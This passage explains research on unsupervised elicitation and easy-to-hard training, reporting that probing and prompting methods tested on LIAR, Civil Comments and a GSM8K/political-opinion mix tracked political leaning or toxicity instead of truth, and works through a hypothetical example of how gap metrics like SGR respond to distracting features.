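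Two tests with ordinary text gave worse results, and easy-to-hard training failed both. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the labels for toxicity at least as well as those for sexually explicit content.

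Another test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC over 0.8, but none of the easy-to-hard or unsupervised methods was much more confident about mathematics than about politics. In a blog post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

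The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels, with a target halfway between true and false for the opinions, and it did well on both parts of the test. The model's hidden states therefore contained the information needed for the task, but the other methods failed to find it without those labels.

The results support the claim that good scores on tidy datasets can be too optimistic, but they don't show how well easy-to-hard training works in general. Going from comparing two numbers to these tests is a much bigger jump than going from high-school to college science. Adding other simple datasets to the easy data made little difference in an early check on GSM8K. None of this data would teach a model to ignore a professor's opinion, though easy problems on which the professor is often wrong might. The tests also used small probes and prompts without written reasoning, and no fine-tuning.

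A distracting feature affects each summary differently. Suppose it lowers the invented model's floor to 40% and its easy-trained score to 45%, while the hard-trained model learns to ignore it and stays at 58%. The gain falls only from 7 points to 5, but the shortfall rises from 3 points to 13, and SGR drops to 0.28. If the feature also lowered the hard-trained model's score to 48%, the shortfall would still be 3 points, the share of the ceiling's accuracy 0.94 and SGR 0.63. Only the accuracies would then show that the easy-trained model's score had fallen by 10 points.
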